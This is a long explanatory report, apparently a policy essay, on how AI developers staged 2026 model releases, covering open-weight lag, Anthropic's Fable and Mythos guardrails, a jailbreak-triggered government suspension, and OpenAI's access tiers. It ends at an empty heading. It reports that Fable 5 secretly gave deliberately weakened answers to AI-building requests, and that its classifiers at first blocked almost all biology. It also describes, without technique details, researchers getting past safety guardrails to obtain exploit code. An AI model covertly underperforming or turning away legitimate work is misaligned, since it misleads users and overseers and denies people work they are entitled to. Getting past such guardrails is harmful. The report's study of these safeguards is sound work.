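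The altered model still fell short of o3, a hosted model OpenAI had released that April, in both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which its internal rules require stronger safeguards. The altered gpt-oss was slightly better in biology than other open models, but on most biology tests some existing open model already came close. In cybersecurity it was no better than models people could already download. OpenAI treated these results as a reason to release the weights.

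The design is stronger than a test of refusals because it assumes that the guardrails will fail. Few attackers could match OpenAI's skill at training models in 2025. But the weights will still be available when training methods and the software for running models as agents have improved, so the test's upper bound on what attackers could do applies only to the time of the test. The test also covered two kinds of danger and left out others, such as fraud.

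OpenAI also kept its best model, GPT-5, on its servers, launching it two days after gpt-oss. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, gives GPT-5 150 points and the larger gpt-oss model 141. By this measure, the larger gpt-oss model was about six months behind OpenAI's hosted models, about level with a small one released in January. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1, already available as open weights, scored 142.

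### Harm added beyond existing tools

OpenAI's comparison with other open models rests on an argument about marginal risk, which holds that a release should be judged by how much harm it adds beyond what people could already do with search engines, textbooks, hired help and older models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a way to assess this risk. An assessor first identifies a threat, then asks how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences handle it. The assessor then looks for evidence of added harm, asks how hard the new harm would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainties.

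A language model can write a convincing fraudulent email, but so can a person, and spam filters and bank checks work against both. If writing was never the fraudster's main difficulty, a model that writes well adds little harm. Kapoor and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image generators had made such images much easier to produce and few defences existed. They found that most research on the dangers of open models had skipped some steps in this analysis and so could not settle whether the models added harm.

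The argument is a good corrective to the habit of listing everything bad a model can do. Its weakness is that the baseline rises with every release, as it did when OpenAI compared each size of GPT-2 with the one before. The choice of baseline matters too. If a hosted model can write an attack but refuses, that attack is not yet available to most criminals, so an open model of equal ability adds more harm than comparing the two models' test scores would suggest.

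Assessments of the cybersecurity risk from open models can become outdated quickly. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk to be low. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next open model, could exploit the delay between the publication of a fix for the Firefox browser and its installation on users' computers. A published fix reveals the flaw, and the model turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. Expert attackers could already do this, so the added harm is that many more people can now afford to. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents being used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

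### How far open models trail

If marginal risk depends on what is already available, the lag between hosted and open models matters a great deal. Researchers usually measure it by taking an open model's score on the day its weights appear and finding the first hosted model that reached the same score. R1, for example, matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 4.3 months, according to *How far behind are open models?*

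Several groups measured the lag in 2026. They include the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, which published CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) in July. The most recent figures come from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

| Source, 2026 | Open model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
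| Epoch AI, May | Best open models since January | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release |
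| Raschka, December | Amazon Ergo | General | 175 days at release |

The lag also depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights appeared on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because the model had not changed in the 29 days between. A new open release can reduce the lag immediately.

These estimates of the lag show no steady trend. Epoch AI's average for general ability rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, while AISI's estimate for cybersecurity fell to 4–7 months, from 6–10 months for most of 2025. The estimates differ partly because they use different tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between two of Anthropic's hosted models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, in coding, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote and kept private. Developers can tune a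 model to public tests, even unintentionally, which makes the lag look shorter than it is. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) also argues that hosted models tend to be more robust and more generally useful than open ones with similar scores.

Differences between the models are clearer on long tasks. AISI runs a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a hosted model released nearly seven months earlier, while on short, separate tasks it was four months behind. One long run with GLM-5.2 cost about $46, compared with $85 for the hosted models it matched and just over a dollar for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

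### A hosted model held back for three months

Suppose a developer has a model ready on 1 January but spends three months improving its guardrails before releasing it as a chatbot on 1 April. Suppose also that an open model of equal ability comes out on 1 May, whatever the developer does. The delay does not change when anyone can get that ability without guardrails, but it shortens from four months to one the period when the public can use it only with guardrails.

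If the lag were two months, roughly that of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open model would arrive around 1 March, before the hosted chatbot opened. The developer would still be refining guardrails for an ability that people could already get without them by downloading the open model. If the lag were seven months, the open model would arrive on 1 August, leaving four months in which the guardrails still mattered.

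How the developer uses the three months therefore matters more than how long the period is. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best hosted models. If nobody outside the company can use the model until April, a hospital's security team has one month to find and fix weaknesses in the hospital's systems before an equally capable open model appears. If the team gets trusted access on 1 January, it has four months.

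Holding a model back could gain more time if open developers depend on hosted releases, for instance through distillation or by learning which new methods work. In the extreme case, where the open model always comes four months after the public launch, the three-month delay would push it from 1 May to 1 August. The actual effect is probably between these cases. Moonshot and Z.ai do their own research, and nobody outside them can say how much they would slow down without hosted models to learn from.

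The published lags also start from a hosted model's public release, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a developer held its model for two months before launch, a measured lag of four months means that the ability existed for six months before anyone could download a model that had it. The example above, which counts from when the model is ready, may therefore underestimate how much time a delay leaves.

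### Open developers start to stage their releases

In 2026 some Chinese developers offered their models as hosted services before releasing the weights. Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3 on its servers on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. In between, UK AISI and CAISI tested the model and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its refusals did not stop the testers. Moonshot later released the weights under its own licence, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported.

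In August, Z.ai announced that it would delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments first. It had trained the model specifically to find software flaws, and GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding known ones, ahead of the leading hosted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google gave defenders almost exactly the same head start with Gemini 4 Argon, but kept its guardrails and monitoring in place afterwards. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people changed or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with the lasting registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable cybersecurity models.

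Alibaba, another large Chinese publisher of open models, has not released the weights of some of its stronger models, including Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, according to Epoch AI's records.

Meta changed course twice in 2026. In April it launched Muse Spark as a hosted model with private weights, which Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called a clean break from Llama. On 10 August it published the weights of a closely related model, Muse Glimmer. Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg on "putting the power of tech into more people's hands". Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) cites another aim from his essay on the subject, that American open models should be the best in the world. In September Meta launched a newer hosted model, Muse Spark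 1.3, and would not say whether it would publish the weights, according to Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

On 15 October Meta published Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and can run on a powerful desktop computer, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Meta said that it had given the model extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds in the company's internal risk rules (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*). Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimated that the week's releases had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. Muse Spark Open remained the leading American open model until Amazon published Ergo on 1 December.

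## Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

While Meta moved back and forth between hosted models and open weights, Anthropic kept its Claude models hosted and changed who could use them and for what. Dario Amodei and six colleagues from OpenAI founded the company in 2021. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), it trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

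Perrigo reported in *Inside Anthropic* that Amodei wanted to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, Amodei put the delay at about six months and said the company had also been unsure how safe the new technology was. NDTV reported that he repeated the argument about a race in a February 2026 podcast.

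The race began anyway about three months after Amodei's decision, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI did so partly because some of its executives feared that a rival would release a chatbot first. One company's restraint can postpone a race only if no other company is close to the same product. Perrigo estimated that the decision cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Amodei told him that the choice was "not totally clear-cut". All the published reasons for the decision come from Anthropic and its chief executive, and date from after ChatGPT's success.

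### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Four years later, Anthropic held back a model for a more specific reason. Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model announced on 7 April 2026, was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, the code that turns a flaw into an attack. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

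Anthropic gave defenders access to Mythos Preview first, through Project Glasswing. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software could use it to search for weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview available to everyone, but it hoped to release models of similar ability once it had guardrails that could block their most dangerous outputs.

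Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, acknowledged that such warnings also promote a model, as GPT-2's critics had complained, but thought the caution was justified this time. He found the published fix for the OpenBSD flaw and confirmed that the code around it was up to 27 years old. He also quoted maintainers of the Linux kernel and of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, who had seen AI-written reports of security flaws go from mostly worthless to often very good within months. In Anthropic's own experiment on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 produced two in several hundred attempts.

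Anthropic tried its new guardrails on a weaker model first. A week after announcing Glasswing, it released Claude Opus 4.7 to all customers with filters that blocked prohibited or high-risk cybersecurity requests. During training, Anthropic had also experimented with reducing the model's cybersecurity skills without reducing its other abilities. Security professionals whose work the filters interrupted could apply to a new Cyber Verification Program.

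If a filter failed on Opus 4.7, an attacker would gain less than from the more capable Mythos Preview, and Anthropic would still learn how the filter worked with real customers. The trial was a good way to find out how often the filter stopped ordinary programmers, but it was a weaker test of resistance to attack because criminals had less reason to try to get past it.

By 2 June, the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the project, in more than 15 countries, some of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the slow part of the work had shifted from finding flaws to checking each report, telling the software's maintainers, and writing and installing a fix. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months,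 and warned that those companies could release them without guardrails against misuse.

### One model, two versions

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some guardrails removed. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, so the public got a model of this class 63 days after the first defenders did. Google later gave defenders a much shorter head start with Gemini 4 Argon.

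A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had guardrails strong enough for such a release. The most likely explanation is that the earlier statement set a higher standard. Anthropic had said that the hard part was making guardrails both strong and precise, and for Fable 5 it gave up precision. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* quotes Dianne Penn, one of Anthropic's heads of product, as saying that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and that the guardrails would catch some legitimate work. Anthropic had also doubled the number of people working on the guardrails in the month before the launch by moving staff from other teams.

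Safety classifiers check Fable 5's conversations for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry content, and for distillation attempts. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model, answers it instead, and the user sees a notice. Customers can also choose to have Fable refuse such requests, according to *Behold Mythos!*.

If the cybersecurity classifier mistakenly flags a programmer's question about why a login page rejects valid passwords, the fallback model, Opus 4.8, can probably still find the bug. A refusal would have given the programmer no help. An attacker who sends a dangerous request gets no more help than Opus 4.8 would have given anyway. Because the fallback makes false alarms less harmful to ordinary users, Anthropic can tolerate more of them.

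Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests to Fable 5 that it expects to be innocent, and calls this a safety margin. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) ranks requests from harmless to dangerous. A request for a chain of exploits is dangerous, while a request to search a program for flaws is ambiguous, because attackers and defenders both make it. If the classifier blocked only dangerous requests, a small misjudgement could let one through, so Anthropic sets the boundary for blocking closer to the harmless end. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also weakens many jailbreaks, because a trick that gets a request just past the boundary may produce only a harmless answer.

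Fable 5's classifier initially blocked almost all of biology. Legitimate researchers often need to work with dangerous material, so their questions can look like those of someone planning harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by studying toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic had also found that its Mythos-class models could beat specialised software at predicting how a genetic change affects the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and it worried that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months, so Anthropic released the model with a crude one and refined it afterwards. OpenAI had done more of this refinement on GPT-4 before releasing it.

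Requests that look like part of a distillation attempt also go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's safety reason is that a competitor could copy Fable's abilities into a model without guardrails and release it. The restriction also protects Anthropic's business.

Anthropic also began to keep all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, even when customers reached the models through another company's service. The records help Anthropic spot attacks split across many requests. It promised not to train models on the data, to log every time a person looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. The policy was a real drawback for business customers whose contracts had let them leave no record with Anthropic, and the company acknowledged that the change hurt its relations with them.

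Fable 5 had another guardrail that was at first hidden from users. When someone asked for help building highly capable AI, such as designing a system for training large models, the model gave a deliberately weakened answer. *Behold Mythos!* quotes Dean W. Ball, a policy analyst, who called this "shockingly hostile". Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. It soon apologised in a statement to Fortune (2026), and users now see a notice when Fable refuses such a request or passes it to a weaker model.

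Few people would have encountered the hidden restriction, but those who did had no way to tell whether a poor answer came from the restriction or from an ordinary mistake. Researchers measuring Fable's skill in this field could also have recorded scores that were too low without knowing why. *Behold Mythos!* objects to the restriction even when users are told about it, because it hampers developers who might compete with Anthropic.

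### The first test results

Anthropic's early data showed a fallback in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, but the rate varied widely between users. A biologist in June would have encountered the fallback constantly, while someone drafting business letters might never have seen it.

Anthropic ran an external bug bounty, which paid people to find weaknesses, and more than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak. However, AISI made progress towards one in a brief first round of tests. An outside partner also sent Fable 5 single requests for help with cyberattacks, some of them using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none.

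A thousand hours is about six months of full-time work for one person, and attackers have much longer to study a public model. Anthropic wrote at the launch that it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks. It aimed to make them so slow and expensive to find that its monitoring would catch an attacker before a jailbreak was widely used.

### Worked example: why most flagged sessions are harmless

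A classifier can be right about most sessions and still be wrong about most of those it flags, because very few people attempt anything dangerous. In an invented example, users start a million sessions, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. The classifier flags 99 per cent of the harmful sessions and 4 per cent of the harmless ones, which keeps the share of flagged sessions below Anthropic's 5 per cent.

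| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 990 | 39,960 | 40,950 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 959,040 | 959,050 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 990 of the 40,950 flagged sessions are harmful, or about 2.4 per cent. For each harmful session, the classifier flags about 40 harmless ones. The same calculation as a formula is:

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}=\frac{0.001\times 0.99}{0.001\times 0.99+0.999\times 0.04}\approx 0.024$$

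Here $p$ is the share of all sessions that are harmful, $s$ is the share of harmful sessions that the classifier flags, and $f$ is the share of harmless sessions that it flags. The result does not depend on the exact numbers. If 1 session in 100 were harmful, four-fifths of the flagged sessions would still be harmless.

A single flag is therefore poor evidence that a user means harm. If Anthropic closed every flagged account, it would mostly punish innocent customers, whereas sending the request to Opus 4.8 inconveniences them only slightly.

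Narrowing the classifier helps ordinary users but can let more attacks through. If Anthropic cuts $f$ from 4 to 1.6 per cent, the number of harmless sessions flagged falls from 39,960 to 15,984. If $s$ also falls from 99 to 95 per cent, the number of harmful sessions missed rises from 10 to 50. Anthropic will hear complaints about false alarms every day but may never learn of the attacks it missed.

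### The suspension

The US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after Fable 5 became public. The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, the company withdrew both models from everyone.

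The law firm Greenberg Traurig reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department issued the order. The firm described it as the first known use of export-control powers of this kind. By Anthropic's count, the company had released Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. It could withdraw the model so quickly only because it had kept the weights on servers.

The order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor and Glasswing partner, who had found a way past Fable's guardrails. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

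Anthropic considered the finding minor and said on 12 June that the flaws were simple and already known. By the end of the month, it had tested other models on the same material. Weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. By the reasoning OpenAI had used for gpt-oss, the bypass added little danger.

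That argument is persuasive about the examples in Amazon's report, but less conclusive about what a persistent attacker could have achieved with the same method. Anthropic ran the tests itself. Its first statement had mentioned only the discovery of flaws, and it acknowledged the exploit code later.

Anthropic also objected to the process. The government's letter did not explain the national security concern, and officials had presented their evidence only orally. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were reason enough to recall a model, almost no leading developer could release a new one.

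The government has explained much less in public. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wrote to Anthropic that the company had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks". He later said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. His wording suggests that the department saw the release as its decision, although Anthropic had made that decision itself on 9 June.

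Neither quotation shows how dangerous officials thought the bypass was. They had some reason to be cautious, because Anthropic had spent two months warning that models of this class could cause severe harm without strong guardrails, and researchers had got past this model's guardrails within days. An official who took the warnings seriously might have preferred to stop the model first and assess the report afterwards. But CAISI, which is part of the same department, tested both the original and the revised guardrails and judged them extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic.

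The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal. Anthropic had worked with the government on a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that it blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

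The 99 per cent figure covers one known technique, so it is weak evidence about new ones. Attackers can also try the same technique many times. If attempts were independent and exactly 1 in 100 succeeded, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Anthropic says the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker, and 100 attempts would give its monitoring many chances to detect the attack.

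Anthropic also agreed to give the government more access. For models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, officials can now test both the model and its guardrails before a broad release, with help from Anthropic's technical staff. Anthropic promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and to provide computing power for their research. It had already been working with them on the approach in the 2 June executive order on advanced AI.

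The outside reactions in ITPro's report came from people at security companies. Keven Knight, chief executive of Talion, thought the United States could not restrict Anthropic's models for long while Chinese developers were catching up. Andrew Bloster of Black Duck expected a lasting "chilling effect" because security leaders had seen a supplier launch a service and then withdraw it worldwide. Mike Britton of Abnormal AI supported giving Mythos to vetted organisations if access controls stayed disciplined.

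The suspension also interrupted the work that Glasswing was meant to speed up. Vetted defenders lost access to Mythos 5 along with everyone else, and partners outside the United States waited longest to get it back. When Anthropic released the successor to Mythos 5 in September, only a set of US organisations could use it, although Glasswing's June expansion had included organisations in more than 15 countries.

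### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

Developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic classes jailbreaks as minor if they reach only the safety margin, narrow if they release a specific harmful behaviour, or universal. It classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June as minor. It also began drafting a common severity scale with four criteria, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

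| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | It helps with a narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

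The first two criteria measure what an attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon the jailbreak could cause real harm. If Anthropic's tests were sound, the bypass in Amazon's report would score low for capability gain, because weaker models could do the same things. A jailbreak that helped even experts attack many kinds of systems would score high on the first two criteria. It would become more urgent if someone posted it online and it worked on the first attempt.

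As in other judgements of marginal risk, the baseline changes over time, so a jailbreak's score can fall simply because weaker models have improved. The proposal also leaves out how to combine the four scores and which result would justify withdrawing a model, the question on which Anthropic and the government had disagreed. For the most severe cases, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate a power grid, Anthropic promised to begin countermeasures as soon as it confirmed the severity. It also set up a programme for outside researchers to report possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5.

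### Narrower guardrails and wider verification

Over the summer, Anthropic narrowed the range of biology requests that Fable 5's classifier redirected to a weaker model. It rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from internal and outside experts, retrained it, and released the new version on 7 August. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent. Fable 5 could now explain a blood test or help a student with biology homework. Requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to the weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5.

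Claude Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the cybersecurity guardrails would interrupt users of its programming tool, Claude Code, about 60 per cent less often per session. The reduction came partly from newly allowing searches for software flaws. The table shows how the limits on public users changed.

| Task | Fable 5 at launch | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
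| Everyday health questions and school biology | Mostly sent to Opus | Fable answers |
| Professional biology and drug development | Sent to Opus | Sent to Opus |
| Finding flaws in a program's source code | Sent to Opus | Fable answers |
| Writing exploits and simulating attacks | Sent to Opus | Sent to Opus |

Anthropic let anyone use Fable 5's successor to find flaws less than three months after the government had stopped Fable 5 over a bypass that made it do so. This supports Anthropic's view that this part of Amazon's finding was minor, although the bypass had also produced exploit code, which Anthropic still did not allow. Defenders therefore had a head start of nearly five months in finding flaws with a model of this class, compared with 63 days for ordinary work.

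Anthropic had commercial reasons to narrow the guardrails. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interruptions. The guardrails also lowered Fable's measured performance. On the programming test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent. The two share an underlying model, so this comparison isolates the effect of the guardrails much better than OpenAI's comparisons of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 did.

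Anthropic also loosened its rule on keeping data. It announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system in which business customers store their conversations on cloud servers they control, automated checks look for misuse, and the customer's own staff normally do any human review. The system was to arrive in phases from the autumn. Until then, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 without Anthropic retaining their data. In June, Anthropic had called 30 days of records important for catching attacks spread over many requests, so it temporarily accepted weaker monitoring of these customers.

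People whose work the guardrails still blocked could apply for vetted access. On 21 August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced plans to expand the Cyber Verification Program, along with $35 million in credits for groups that help secure open-source software. On 6 October the program gained three tiers, so that security teams could apply for the level that suited their work, and the Glasswing partners moved to the Specialized Access tier. A separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, relaxes only the biology guardrails for professional researchers, so a drug company can use the model to design molecules without getting help with exploits.

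Anthropic kept this arrangement of one model in a public and a vetted version when it released the 5.2 models on 9 November, and cut the price by a fifth (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The two versions scored almost the same on a test of scientific research tasks, with 74.6 per cent for Fable and 75.3 for Mythos (*Claude Mythos 5.2*). Since June, Anthropic had launched each public version on the same day as its restricted counterpart, so vetted users no longer got new models earlier than the public, but they could use them for more kinds of work.

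Anthropic still decides which results make a model safe enough to release in this way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the new model had not reached the company's next threshold for biological danger, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what score would meet it. He disagreed with its decision that the model had not reached a separate threshold for autonomy. Outside testing has also varied between versions. ITPro reported that Anthropic had left AISI out of the pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so with one of its models. The system card for Mythos 5.2 again included a section on AISI's tests.

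## GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic was releasing a public version of a model and a version for vetted users on the same day. OpenAI changed who got access first with each of its main releases that year. GPT-5.5 went first to people who used OpenAI's own products, including Codex, its programming tool, which usually gets new models at the same time as ChatGPT. GPT-5.6 went first to a short list of companies known to the US government, and GPT-6 Astra went first to vetted organisations.

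| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| First users | Paying users of ChatGPT and Codex, 23 April | About 20 partners, through the API and Codex, 26 June | Organisations in the Daybreak Access programme, 3 September |
| Next users | API customers, 24 April | Users of ChatGPT, Codex and the API, 9 July | Paying ChatGPT users and API customers, promised within days |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity rating | High | High | Critical |
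| Attacks on well-protected software in OpenAI's tests | Flaws and parts of an attack | Flaws and parts of an attack | Complete attacks |

### A day between the chatbot and the API

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 six weeks after GPT-5.4. Goldman (2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers at the time, so most users had to stay with older models. Programmers also had to wait for API access, which needed "different safeguards" that OpenAI was still working on with partners and customers, according to its *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). In *A pelican for GPT-5.5 via the semi-official Codex backdoor API*, Willison (2026) called the missing API access the launch's "one notable omission" and, as his title suggests, reached the model through Codex instead.

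GPT-5.5 came to the API the next day, and OpenAI updated the system card. The enforcement section of the 23 April version did not mention the API. The new version describes the safety identifier for end users and a measure for customers who do a lot of cybersecurity work or sell programming tools. OpenAI wants these customers either to preserve content that its classifiers flag as a severe cybersecurity risk, so that OpenAI's staff can investigate, or to share what they know about threats. Most other customers kept their existing terms.

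A day is too short to learn much from chatbot users, so OpenAI was probably finishing its arrangements with API customers rather than trying the model on the public first. It had waited much longer to offer an API version of deep research, a ChatGPT tool that searches the web and writes long reports. Subscribers got the tool in February 2025, but the API version didn't open until June. OpenAI explained in its *Deep research System Card* (2025) that it was keeping the model out of the API while it reconsidered how to assess the risk of AI persuading people. A program connected to an API could write thousands of tailored political messages an hour, far more than a person could produce in a chat window.

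### GPT-5.5's guardrails and trusted access

OpenAI rates dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, a set of internal rules first published in December 2023. A model is rated Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 one level lower, at High. The model could search protected software for days and found credible flaws, but it was poor at judging which were worth pursuing and never completed an attack on that software. It completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts.

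AISI also tested the guardrails. Its experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had given them. OpenAI then changed the guardrails several times, but a configuration problem in the version it supplied prevented AISI from checking the final guardrails. OpenAI reports that these blocked all the serious jailbreaks its other outside testers had confirmed. That is some reassurance, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to customers before AISI could confirm that the universal jailbreak had been fixed.

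OpenAI also tightened its classifiers for the launch and warned that some users might find them "annoying initially". The classifiers blocked ordinary users from running large-scale automated searches for software flaws and from chaining several exploits into one attack. Security professionals could apply to do both through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that OpenAI had introduced with GPT-5.3-Codex. Verified users got GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions, starting in Codex. Organisations that defend critical infrastructure could apply for more permissive models, such as GPT-5.4-Cyber, if they met strict security requirements.

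OpenAI asked a council of cybersecurity advisers which security work its models should be open to everyone for, and which they should restrict. The advisers thought people should remain free to study software they own, open-source software and laboratory systems, as long as the model's output served defence, for example by reproducing a crash or checking that a fix works. They wanted to limit some more advanced work to verified defenders. OpenAI presented the programme as a way to widen access "without requiring OpenAI to centrally decide who is allowed to defend themselves". But it checked applicants' identities and set the rules, so it still decided who could use its own model for such work.

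### The executive order of 2 June

The US government soon took part in deciding who got new models. President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' cybersecurity abilities and a voluntary process for releasing the models. The director of the National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

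Under the voluntary process, a developer can ask whether its model is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and work with officials to choose those partners. The public gets access after the partners, but the order sets no waiting period for public release. An earlier draft had asked for government access up to 90 days before release, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026).

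The order states that nothing in this part of it authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. Other parts direct officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Officials must also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. This could help with the backlog from Anthropic's Glasswing partners, who were finding flaws faster than anyone could repair them.

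### Twenty partners before ChatGPT

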